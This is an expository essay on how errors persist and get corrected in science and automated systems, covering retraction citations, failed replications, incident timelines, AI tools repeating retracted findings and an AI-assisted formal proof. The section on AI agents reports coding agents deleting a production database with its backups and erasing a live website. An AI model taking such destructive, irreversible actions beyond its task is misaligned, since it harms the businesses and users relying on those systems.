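In December 2005 the journal *Chest* published a trial in which a diet rich in omega-3 fatty acids appeared to reduce inflammation and improve exercise capacity in people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The journal retracted it in October 2008, after a university found that one of the authors had falsified data. The correction took just under three years, which is fairly ordinary.

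Over the following eleven years, at least 112 more publications cited the trial, and 107 of them did not mention the retraction. Forty-four of these described the trial's methods or results. A 2017 set of teaching materials from the European Society for Clinical Nutrition and Metabolism used the trial. Of the five publications that mentioned the retraction, three came from researchers studying this case.

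Some authors picked up the trial's claims second-hand. About 2,500 publications cited something that cited the trial, but most of them had no reason to repeat its claims. When researchers read 152 of those most likely to have done so, they found 23 that possibly passed on the false results. Jason Hu, who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, therefore overstates this when he writes in *When Errors Become Consensus* (2026) that the claims had spread into thousands of further articles. Of the 23 publications, 18 had relied on the same review article, so review articles may be a good place to intercept an error.

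Not all the authors who cited the trial were careless. A search for its title on ScienceDirect, one of the sites that carried it, listed the retraction notice 82nd out of 194 results. The retraction removed the evidence for the claim, but no one had shown the claim to be false. By 2020 nobody had published a sound trial with the same aim, so an author who wanted to cite a trial on the question had no better option.

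To estimate how often researchers cite retracted papers, Gracia drew a random sample of papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. Later work cited 53% of them a year or more after the retraction. The median number of such citations across the whole sample was one per paper, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210. OpenAlex, the citation index Gracia used, had marked nearly all of the sampled papers as retracted, so anyone who looked them up there could have known.

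Retraction reduces citations, with estimates from comparisons with similar papers ranging from 35% to 65%. But a notice may have less effect if it comes when citations are already declining. The Scientist reported on a group of problematic clinical trials whose citations peaked about four to five years after publication and then declined, whether or not a journal had posted a warning. The researchers who studied these trials blamed the years of delay before the notices appeared, by which time other authors had already used the trials in their own work.

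In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) followed 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition. About 72% needed repair because an editor had added them either before the retraction or afterwards without a warning. These citations went unrepaired for a median of 3.68 years. Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article in a minute, so nearly all of the delay must come from editors not noticing the problem or not getting round to fixing it.

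Wikipedia's RetractionBot program flags citations of retracted papers in an article's reference list. Editors tended to repair flagged citations sooner, although a person still had to remove the citation or write a warning that readers would see. They took longer to repair citations of papers that scientists had cited often. Shi and colleagues observed these patterns without running an experiment, but the faster repair of flagged citations is what one would expect if automatic tools can help people notice errors sooner and leave the judgement to them.

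### Citations after a failed replication

A replication repeats a study to see whether its result holds. Journals don't have to post a notice on the original paper when a replication fails, so scientists have to find out about the failure themselves and decide what it means.

On average, a public replication failure seems to change researchers' behaviour only a little. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy looked at 80 papers from three replication projects and found that papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated. The gap didn't close after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations acknowledged the failure. Experts who bet on the outcomes before anyone ran the replications predicted them well, which suggests that many people in the field already knew which results were weak. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect that reviewers accept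 less reliable evidence when a result is interesting, though they say their data can't establish the cause.

Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, studied 98 psychology articles from 2008 that other researchers had tried to replicate by 2015. A failed replication reduced an article's citations by an estimated 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited the attempt to replicate it.

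A larger study, *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023), found a clearer effect. It compared the citations of 228 papers that had failed to replicate with the number predicted from each paper's earlier trend. After the failure, citations were 14% lower than predicted, at about 21 a year instead of 24, and the gap grew over time. The failures were not randomly assigned, so other criticism in the same years may account for some of the decline.

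A real but modest drop in citations would fit both psychology studies. Clark and colleagues calculate that it takes about 100 failed papers to detect the immediate drop reliably, and von Hippel's sample had fewer than that because some of its 98 papers replicated successfully. Approving citations have probably fallen by more than 14%, since some of the remaining citations are critical. Still, psychologists kept citing the failed papers only modestly less often than before for years after the evidence against them came out.

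### Debate and turnover

Popper relied on criticism to expose mistakes, but people don't respond only to the evidence in a criticism. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (Eriksson and Simpson, 2013) reports three experiments on how far a failed replication changed belief in the original finding. Belief fell sharply when the failure appeared in the same journal as the original, but less when it appeared in a different one. It also fell sharply when the original researchers conceded that they had been wrong. Editors could therefore shorten the second stage, agreement, with very little effort by publishing refutations of their journals' own papers.

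Authors often don't concede, so a debate can go on unresolved. *Psychology, replication & beyond* describes believers in an effect pointing to the successful replications while sceptics point to the failures. It says psychologists mostly give up a hypothesis because they lose interest in it. If so, many disputed ideas disappear without either side persuading the other.

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Several studies between 1978 and 1995 tested whether established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices, and found little evidence that they do.

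*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) reviews those tests but examines ordinary science instead. The researchers used funding, citations, patents and honours to select 12,935 leading life scientists, or "stars", in the United States. Between 1975 and 2003, 452 of them died while still active in research, at an average age of 61. For each paper that a star led in the last five years of life, an algorithm found other papers on the same topic, and together these made up a small subfield. The researchers then compared 3,076 subfields that lost their star with 31,142 similar ones whose star was still alive. This comparison separates the effect of the death from the usual rise and decline of a research topic.

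After a star's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The outsiders' contribution kept growing, and after five years it made up for the collaborators' decline. The increase was largest among the papers that became most influential: outsiders published about 38% more papers that ended up in the top 1% by citations, but no more of the least-cited papers. Most of these outsiders had done little work in the subfield before. They took up its central questions but drew on different earlier research.

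The stars had apparently not blocked outsiders from entering their fields. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on panels awarding federal health research grants, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge a leading figure. But entry stayed lower where the star's close collaborators controlled funding or publication.

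The study measured what scientists worked on and how often others cited them, so it is weaker evidence for Planck than it appears. It doesn't show that the dead scientists had been wrong or that the newcomers were right. Azoulay and colleagues say that the newcomers' results need not contradict what the field already believed, and a separate measure suggested that new ideas mostly developed alongside the old ones. The result does agree with March's simulation, in which turnover helped because newcomers held different beliefs from existing members. It also shows how slow turnover is. If an error persists because nobody wants to challenge the person who holds it, waiting for that person to leave can take most of a career.

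### Forgetting and correcting

Attention to old work also fades without anyone dying or losing an argument. It does so in two phases, a steep fall and then a long, slow decline, and the pattern is much the same for physics papers, patents, songs, films and the biographies of athletes. A simple model explains this with two kinds of memory. Let $u$ be the attention that a work gets because people are talking about it, and $v$ the attention it gets through written records:

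$$\frac{du}{dt} = -(p+r)\,u \qquad\qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = r\,u - q\,v$$

Talk dies away at a rate $p$ and turns into records at a rate $r$, and the records lose attention at a much slower rate $q$. If the work starts with an amount $N$ of attention, all of it talk, the total after a time $t$ is

$$S(t) = \frac{N}{p+r-q}\left[(p-q)\,e^{-(p+r)t} + r\,e^{-qt}\right]$$

For example, with $p = 0.25$, $r = 0.1$ and $q = 0.005$ a year, attention falls to 41% of its starting level after five years, 30% after ten and 24% after forty. In the real data, records become a larger source of attention than talk after about 5.6 years for songs and 20 to 30 years for biographies.

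Attention to a finding therefore falls quickly at first, but some of it can last for decades once the finding is in textbooks and databases. The model also has no term for whether a finding is true. It was fitted by comparing works that had attracted similar amounts of attention, without any measure of their accuracy, so it can't show whether errors fade faster than true findings. The extra citations of papers that failed to replicate suggest that errors may even fade more slowly in some fields.

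This is the main difference between forgetting and correcting, and a little arithmetic makes it precise. Suppose a field holds 100 beliefs, of which 80 are true. If it drops half of them at random, it keeps about 40 true beliefs and 10 false ones, so it is still right 80% of the time. What happens next depends on the replacements. If a share $a$ of the old beliefs is true, the field replaces a share $d$ of them at random, and a share $b$ of the new ones is true, then the share of true beliefs becomes

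$$a' = a + d\,(b - a)$$

This is an improvement only if $b$ is greater than $a$. If 90% of the 50 new beliefs are true, 85% of the field's beliefs end up true, and if half of the new ones are true, the share falls to 65%. Faster replacement (a larger $d$) only brings the better or worse result sooner. Unlike random loss, criticism can remove false beliefs at a higher rate than true ones. If it removes half of the false beliefs and only 5% of the true ones, 88% of the remaining beliefs are true before the field has learned anything new.

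Likewise, when someone retires, a field loses everything that person knew, including what nobody wrote down. This turnover corrects the field's errors only if the successor's beliefs have passed better tests.

Scientists have overlooked important truths as well as errors. In 1865 Gregor Mendel worked out from his experiments that organisms inherit what biologists now call genes. Few scientists noticed until 1900, when three botanists brought the work to light. Hu describes the finding as "correct, published, but effectively invisible for thirty-five years". Scientists could recover it only because it was in print. Its champion William Bateson then argued with the statistician Karl Pearson for another six years before it won general attention.

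Written records also help keep errors from returning, provided they include the reasons for rejecting those errors. Retraction notices and published refutations give the next generation these reasons. When a field merely loses interest in a mistaken idea, it leaves no such reasons, and someone can revive the idea in good faith.

### Are errors outpacing corrections?

In his August 2026 essay, Hu makes a stronger claim than the first premise. He argues that science can correct itself only while corrections keep up with new errors, and that they no longer do. His opening example is Liebig's meat extract.

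The chemist Justus von Liebig believed that protein was the only true nutrient and that it powered the muscles. In 1865 he began selling Extract of Meat, a syrup that people drank as a restorative "beef tea". Doctors and Florence Nightingale recommended it. That same year Adolf Fick and Johannes Wislicenus climbed the Faulhorn in the Swiss Alps on a diet without protein. They measured the energy they spent and the nitrogen they excreted, which shows how much protein the body has broken down. They found that fats and carbohydrates had fuelled the climb. Later studies found hardly any protein in the extract.

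The first evidence against Liebig's theory came out in the year he launched the product. Most of the delay came in the second stage, agreement. Liebig attacked his critics and never rigorously tested the theory, and the extract kept selling for decades. Hu also links Liebig to today's market for protein supplements, but gives no evidence that separates his influence from the many other reasons people buy them.

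Liebig's error is a good example of slow correction, but it fits poorly with Hu's view that errors used to do limited damage because they spread slowly, through reviews and textbooks that took years to write. Liebig's error spread widely through medicine and commerce without any computers. The essay contains no measurements of how fast errors spread then or now, so the claim that they have outrun corrections rests on the three causes Hu names: persistence, supply and recursion.

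The citation studies provide the best evidence, which is for persistence. On supply, Hu points to paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated manuscripts to researchers who need publications. He cites an analysis in which their output grew exponentially over the past decade and reached thousands of suspect articles a year. Journals have also increased retractions, to a record of more than 10,000 in 2023. Nobody can tell from these figures whether retractions are keeping up with fabrication, because the number of undetected fabricated papers is unknown.

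Exponential growth gives Hu's worry some force, though. Suppose the number of fake papers published each year doubles every two years (an invented figure), and journals retract every one of them two and a half years after publication. The number of papers retracted this year would then be only 42% of the number of fake papers published this year, so the backlog would keep growing despite perfect detection. To keep up, journals would have to retract papers sooner or stop more of them before publication.

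Hu uses "recursion" to mean that AI systems repeat flawed claims in new text, which people and other AI systems then take as further support for those claims. Part of his case is model collapse, in which models degrade when they learn from other models' output. That is a question for experiments on AI. Several people have tested the simpler question of whether AI systems repeat retracted findings.

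### Retracted findings in AI systems

Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield and colleagues asked ChatGPT to evaluate 217 retracted or publicly questioned articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retraction or the criticism, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. The researchers did not ask whether the articles had been retracted, but a careful human reviewer would be expected to mention such problems.

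Tools made for researchers did somewhat better, but their results varied widely. *MIT Technology Review* asked four of them questions based on 21 retracted papers, and the AI Incident Database has reposted its report. Elicit used 5 of the papers in its answers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, and none of the four gave a warning. Some of the companies have since made changes, so these numbers may no longer describe their products.

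Gracia searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, and estimates that it contains about 12,200 of them. For 79% of these, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. The European Union publishes official corrections to its legal acts, but in one legal training dataset, 95.5% of the passages Gracia could check still had the original mistake. In a random sample of 100 such mistakes, 46 changed something substantial, such as a figure, the responsible authority or the cases to which a rule applied.

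He then asked five openly available models 59 questions about corrected passages of EU law. More than half of their answers gave neither the mistaken version nor the corrected one. When they gave one of the two, it was the mistaken version 45% of the time. Shown both versions side by side, they chose the correct one in 53% of cases, barely better than chance. But when each version carried its date and a label that identified the official correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time.

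A single AI model did nearly all of the study's reading and judging, six of the planned quality checks failed, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops tools in this area. He also did not show that the models' wrong answers came from the datasets he had examined. These problems affect the result with the labels less, because it requires only counting which version each model picked, but the label made that task easy.

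Much of the delay at the fourth stage seems to have little to do with slow human thinking. With EU law, officials had already noticed the mistakes, agreed on them and published corrections, but dataset builders had copied the old text without them. Crossref, which registers scholarly publications, already provides machine-readable retraction data, so dataset builders could remove or label retracted papers automatically. Hu wants publishers and AI companies to build this kind of connection so that corrections reach the same places as the claims they correct. However, Gracia tested labels only in the question put to a model, and nobody knows yet whether labels in the training data would work as well.

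## Incident reports on errors in automated systems

Retraction records mostly describe human mistakes, but the argument's second premise is that automated systems spread errors faster than anyone corrects them. Serious computer failures are a good way to test this premise because regulators and companies often publish timelines of them, sometimes accurate to the second. Some of these timelines support the premise. In others, the software made errors quickly, but most of the delay in correcting them came from officials who didn't believe the people reporting them.

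### Trading errors

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell 1,000 points in minutes, and most prices recovered within the hour. A mutual fund company was using a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. Each minute, whatever the price, the program was set to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of those traded across the whole market in the previous minute.

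This rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and began trading them back and forth among themselves. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the official findings, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts in about fifteen seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. The extra trading made the market look busy, so the program sold faster. The same fund manager had once spread a sale of similar size over five hours, partly by hand.

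*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes a timeline from the US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Selling began at 2:32 p.m. By 2:45:28, buy orders for the E-mini had fallen to less than 1% of their morning level, and the exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed no trades. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its earlier level.

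It is hard to prove from one event that the pause caused the recovery, but individual shares offer a rough comparison. They had no such pause that day, and some kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, some at a penny or $100,000 a share. Many trading firms' systems had shut down automatically and separately, which left fewer buyers, whereas the E-mini pause stopped that whole market at once and gave buyers time to return.

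The exchange stopped the fall without knowing the cause. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), the preliminary findings came out on 18 May and the full findings on 30 September, so the explanation took nearly five months. Kirilenko and colleagues mention that a market data company still disputed how the fund had placed its orders, and that a later study contradicted the company.

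Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had no automatic brake of this kind. On 1 August 2012 it made millions of unintended trades in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to one server that a technician missed when copying new trading code to Knight's eight servers. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and nobody had tested the function since. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, so when the market opened, the eighth server ran the old function, which kept trading after customers' orders were filled and made 4 million trades from 212 orders.

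Knight had a chance to catch the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01, its system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw the unwanted shares piling up but couldn't quickly tell where they were coming from. Engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started running Power Peg too.

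Knight had no rule for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting it would have stopped the losses without anyone having to find the missed server. Knight also had a warning the previous October, when leftover test data cost it nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem but didn't check whether other systems could also send bad orders.

### Updates that reach every machine

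CrowdStrike's faulty update also spread very fast. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released it at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, or about 109,000 a minute. The affected devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services.

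Withdrawing the update protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't repair those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by the afternoon of 29 July, California time, almost eleven days after the release. Most of the delay was therefore in the fourth stage, spreading the repair.

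The company had tested the software, but the tests missed a mismatch that dated from February. The update contained search patterns for 21 pieces of information, while the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. The tests had used a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st place, so the program never had to look up the missing value. A separate automatic checker approved the July update because it was also designed for 21 values, so its error was correlated with the error in the tests. Four earlier updates of this type had worked, which gave the engineers more confidence than the tests justified.

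CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, but it sent these smaller updates to everyone at once so that customers could respond quickly to new attacks. If it had started with 1% of the affected machines and taken the same 78 minutes to notice and withdraw the update, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since introduced staged releases for these updates too.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, also used a fast channel to keep up with attackers. Every five minutes, it generated a file that helped its machines recognise automated visitors, and sent it across its whole network. Cloudflare (2025) reports that at 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, its staff changed the permissions on a database, and the file began to fill with duplicate entries. The file normally had about 60 entries, and the software could load no more than 200. Once the file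 passed that limit, the software failed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

An automatic test picked up the problem at 11:31, eleven minutes after serious failures began, but the engineers weren't confident of the cause until 13:37. Only part of the database produced bad files at first, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, happened to go down too, making an attack seem more likely. At 14:24 the engineers stopped new files from going out, and at 14:30 they sent an old one that worked. The last services recovered at 17:06.

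In this incident, the error was noticed quickly and was simple to repair, but the engineers took two hours to agree on what had gone wrong. At 13:05, before they knew the cause, they reduced the damage by routing two important services around the failing software.

### Mistakes involving AI agents

Public reports on mistakes by AI agents give less detail than these post-mortems, and the companies involved sometimes dispute them. Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week of March 2026. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, one stopped customers from checking out, using their accounts or seeing prices for six hours. According to a *Financial Times* report cited by Fortune (2026), an internal document first listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a series of incidents, but the reference had been removed before managers met to discuss it. Amazon replied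 that only one incident involved AI tools and that AI had written none of the code at fault. It said an engineer had followed wrong advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

If Amazon's account is right, the error began with an old page that nobody had corrected, much like the outdated EU legal texts that Gracia found in training data. The agent based its advice on that page, and the engineer could have caught the mistake but acted on the advice. This fits Conitzer's worry that people will defer to AI systems they are supposed to check, although a single incident can't show how often they do.

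Agents can also do damage too quickly for anyone to intervene. In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misread a routine task and deleted the main database and all the backups of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the deletion took 9 seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, 12,000 times as long. An AI system wrote the OECD's summary, so these figures may be unreliable.

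Fortune (2026) reported that a small setup mistake on a new laptop led an agent to erase a live website instead of cleaning up duplicates. The site's owner, Alexey Grigorev, recovered his data with Amazon's help and concluded that he had relied too much on the agent by letting it both plan and carry out the changes. Amazon's cloud business also reportedly had a 13-hour outage in December 2025, after its Kiro agent decided to delete and rebuild a system. Amazon blamed badly configured access controls, according to The Decoder. The two accounts could both be true, since the agent could delete only what its permissions allowed.

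Finding errors faster can also lead people to make new ones. In November 2026, a run of outages locked Americans out of bank accounts, kept them off flights and cut off their email. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks and the National Security Agency traced outages to hurried repairs of security flaws that AI had found. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) also describes repairs that caused system failures. But *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) points out that the outages probably had no single cause. If the banks are right, AI sped up finding errors more than people could safely speed up repairing them.

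### Horizon and Robodebt

In 1999, branches of the UK Post Office began using Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon could make it look as though money was missing from a branch. The self-employed subpostmasters who ran the branches had to make up any shortfall themselves, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Over about sixteen years, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

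Subpostmasters noticed the errors almost immediately. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in North Wales, reported unexplained shortfalls in 2000, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Correction failed at the second stage, agreeing that the system was at fault. In the first volume of its final report (2025), the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still kept insisting that Horizon's data were accurate.

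The law made this position easier to defend. From 2000, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. Most of that evidence was in Fujitsu's records, which a subpostmaster accused of theft had little chance of seeing. Every branch used the same software, so similar complaints from many branches should have pointed to a common fault. But helpline staff told callers that nobody else had the problem, and the Post Office treated each shortfall as a separate case of dishonesty or carelessness.

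Bates and more than 500 others eventually sued. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon contained bugs that had caused shortfalls, and the judge compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat. In May 2024 Parliament passed a single law that cleared most of the remaining convicted subpostmasters, some of whom had already died.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the software did what its designers intended, but the rule it followed was wrong. The government wanted to find welfare recipients it had overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held only totals for a year or another longer period. The scheme divided those totals evenly across fortnights and compared the result with the income people had reported.

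A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. The scheme would average those earnings over all 26 fortnights, so the person would seem to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The government would then demand money back even though every report had been correct. Officials had previously checked about 20,000 such mismatches a year by hand. After automating most of the process in 2016, the government sent around 20,000 notices a week and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing.

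The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. The government began the scheme anyway in 2015. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals also found debts calculated this way unlawful. The department didn't appeal, but it continued the scheme. Because the tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, other recipients couldn't easily use them. The Royal Commission also found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, whose job was to investigate complaints like these.

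The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court, and it began refunds the next year. In 2021 the court said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Automation let the government send demands much faster than officials could have by hand, but it doesn't explain why the government kept sending them after its own lawyers had raised doubts.

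### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

When regulators agree that a machine is dangerous, they can act within days. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed soon after take-off and killed all 157 people on board. China grounded the model the next day, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did so on 13 March. Hundreds of aircraft worldwide stopped flying.

This was the second 737 MAX crash, however. The first, of a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018, killed 189 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led an automatic system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Within days of the Lion Air crash, investigators had data pointing to the sensor and the automatic nose-down commands, and in November the FAA sent airlines a procedure for pilots to follow. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, there could be about fifteen more fatal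 crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

The US grounding came 135 days after the first crash but only three days after the second. The FAA acted after satellite data showed that the two aircraft had followed similar paths. Fixing the problem took much longer than deciding to ground the aircraft. The FAA didn't clear the model to fly again until November 2020, after changes to its software and to pilot training.

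### Comparing the times

Each delay in the table starts at the error's first harmful effect. "Halted" means that the error stopped causing new harm or that people stopped acting on it.

| Case | First effect | Noticed after | Halted after | Repaired after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | 6 May 2010, 2:32 p.m. | 13 minutes, by an automatic check | 13 minutes | 36 minutes (E-mini only) |
| Knight Capital | 1 August 2012, 9:30 a.m. | Almost at once | About 45 minutes | Never: it lost over $460 million |
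| CrowdStrike | 19 July 2024, 04:09 UTC | Time not given | 78 minutes | Nearly 11 days, for about 99% of machines |
| Cloudflare | 18 November 2025, 11:20 UTC | 11 minutes | 3 hours 4 minutes | 5 hours 46 minutes |
| PocketOS | April 2026 | Time not given | 9 seconds, when the agent had finished | 30 hours |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 29 October 2018 | Days | 4½ months | 2 years |
| Robodebt | 2015 | Before it began | More than 4 years | 5 years, when refunds began |
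| Horizon | 1999 | About a year | About 16 years, when prosecutions ended | About 25 years, when Parliament cleared most of those convicted |

The measured correction time depends on the starting point chosen. Knight's fault had been on its servers since 2005 and CrowdStrike's mismatch had existed for almost five months, but neither did any harm until a later change activated it. Cloudflare gives two starting times, 11:20 for serious failures in its network and 11:28 for the first errors on customers' traffic.

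The CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and Knight incidents all support the second premise, since in each case the error spread faster than people could stop it. The first two show how quickly a fault can spread when many machines run copies of the same software. At Knight, one server failed because it differed from the other seven, and engineers then made the problem worse by changing those seven to match it. The flash crash is an exception, because the exchange had an automatic check that worked as fast as the trading.

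Only the flash crash had a feedback loop like the one in the equation for delayed correction. The CrowdStrike update could reach only the company's customers, and one computer crashing didn't make others crash. These incidents are therefore good evidence that errors can spread quickly through existing machines, but weak evidence about errors that pass from one generation of AI to the next.

Stopping an error was usually quicker than repairing it, partly because people can stop a process before they understand what is wrong with it. The exchange stopped E-mini trading this way, while Knight lost a great deal of money because its engineers looked for the fault first. But stopping a system is only practical if people can manage without it for a while. Airlines had other aircraft to fly, whereas Cloudflare couldn't simply switch off its network. A stop can also come too late, as it would have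 at PocketOS, where the agent had finished before anyone could act.

The longest delays occurred because people in charge did not believe complaints, but the type of error also matters. A crashed computer is obviously broken, but a false debt looks like a real one until someone checks it against other evidence. The Post Office and the Australian government left this checking to people with little power and few records. An AI system that gives plausible wrong answers would be more like Horizon than like CrowdStrike's update, so being able to withdraw it quickly might not help much if nobody in charge believes the complaints.

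We can't tell from these cases how often automated systems fail, because people write long reports mainly about dramatic failures. Cloudflare's system made a new version of its file every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year, and the company says it had gone more than six years without another outage that stopped most of its core traffic. Automatic checks may have caught many bad updates in that time without anyone writing about them. Companies also write many of the reports themselves and have reasons to make their own decisions look good. Knight agreed to the SEC's order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

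Even fewer repairs may leave a public record if AI agents take over incident response. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses a proposal by the software engineer Boris Tane to make AI agents the first to respond when a system fails. They would investigate, fix what they could and call a person only for something new. Tane, who has started a company to build this, doubts that most teams will adopt it. Hochstein expects "wild" incidents involving AI, and points out that the agents are themselves extremely complex software. If he is right, those incidents will produce reports, but the agents' successful repairs may go unrecorded unless someone decides to log and count them.

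## Tests of how well AI finds errors

Tane's plan to let AI agents repair failing systems would work only if the agents could recognise mistakes, including their own. How well they do this depends largely on whether they have an external check. With one, AI has found in days mistakes that experts had missed for decades. Its record is mixed when there is no such check, and extra AI reviewers can then add surprisingly little.

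### A 40-year-old mistake in a proof

Proof checkers are an unusually strict external check, because they accept a proof only if every step follows from definitions, basic axioms or earlier steps. Ordinary proofs leave many small steps to the reader, so someone first has to formalise the proof, which means rewriting it in a formal language such as Lean with nothing left out. This used to be so laborious that few people tried it on long proofs.

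In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and reverse, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups are the ones that don't break down into smaller groups, and the classification lists all the finite ones. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

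Nobody can formalise a false step, so mistakes in the original show up as places where the formal proof won't go through. Most were minor, such as typing errors, wrong table entries and conditions that an author had forgotten to state. But in 34 places the team had to depart from the published record in ways that Axiom considered noteworthy. The most serious involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, traces the flaw to a 1986 proof that relied on a claim that fails for the group PSL₂(49). The team worked with the mathematicians Lyons and Solomon to fill the gap with a new theorem based on Solomon's work from 1976.

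The correction delay was therefore about 40 years, but the error did little damage. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true even though its proof was wrong, so results that depend on it still stand. Apparently nobody had noticed the flaw, so nobody had been defending the proof against critics the way Liebig defended his meat extract. Mathematicians did know about another gap, which remained when they announced the classification in 1983, and they filled it in 2004 with a further 1,221 pages.

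People could have run the same check without AI, but it would have taken far longer. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that fifteen people took six years to formalise one part of the classification, the Feit-Thompson theorem, whose original proof fills 255 pages. At that pace, the same number of people would need about 350 years for 15,000 pages. This estimate is probably too high, because later work can reuse earlier definitions and the tools have improved. The same report describes a team based at Tsinghua University whose AI system formalised that theorem and three others in about seven months. The system stops when it finds something doubtful and asks a person.

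### What a proof checker leaves to people

A small part of Lean called the kernel makes the final check on each step of a proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the kernel checked every logical step of Axiom's proof. Nobody has to read the proof's 43.1 million lines or trust the agents that wrote them, because the kernel rejects a false step no matter who wrote it. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, but the kernel is small enough for experts to examine closely.

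The kernel checks the proof against the statement written in Lean, which may not be the statement the mathematician had in mind. Suppose someone wants to prove a fact about all even numbers but accidentally writes a statement about all even numbers that are also odd. No such numbers exist, so the statement is true whatever it claims about them, and the kernel accepts a very short proof. Other slips are harder to see. Lean's standard library sets 1 divided by 0 equal to 0 so that division always gives an answer, and a formula copied from a textbook may therefore mean something different when a denominator is zero.

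Programs have the same problem. A company might ask for proof that its sorting program always returns a list in order. A program that throws away its input and returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list is in order. The specification should also have required the output to contain everything in the input.

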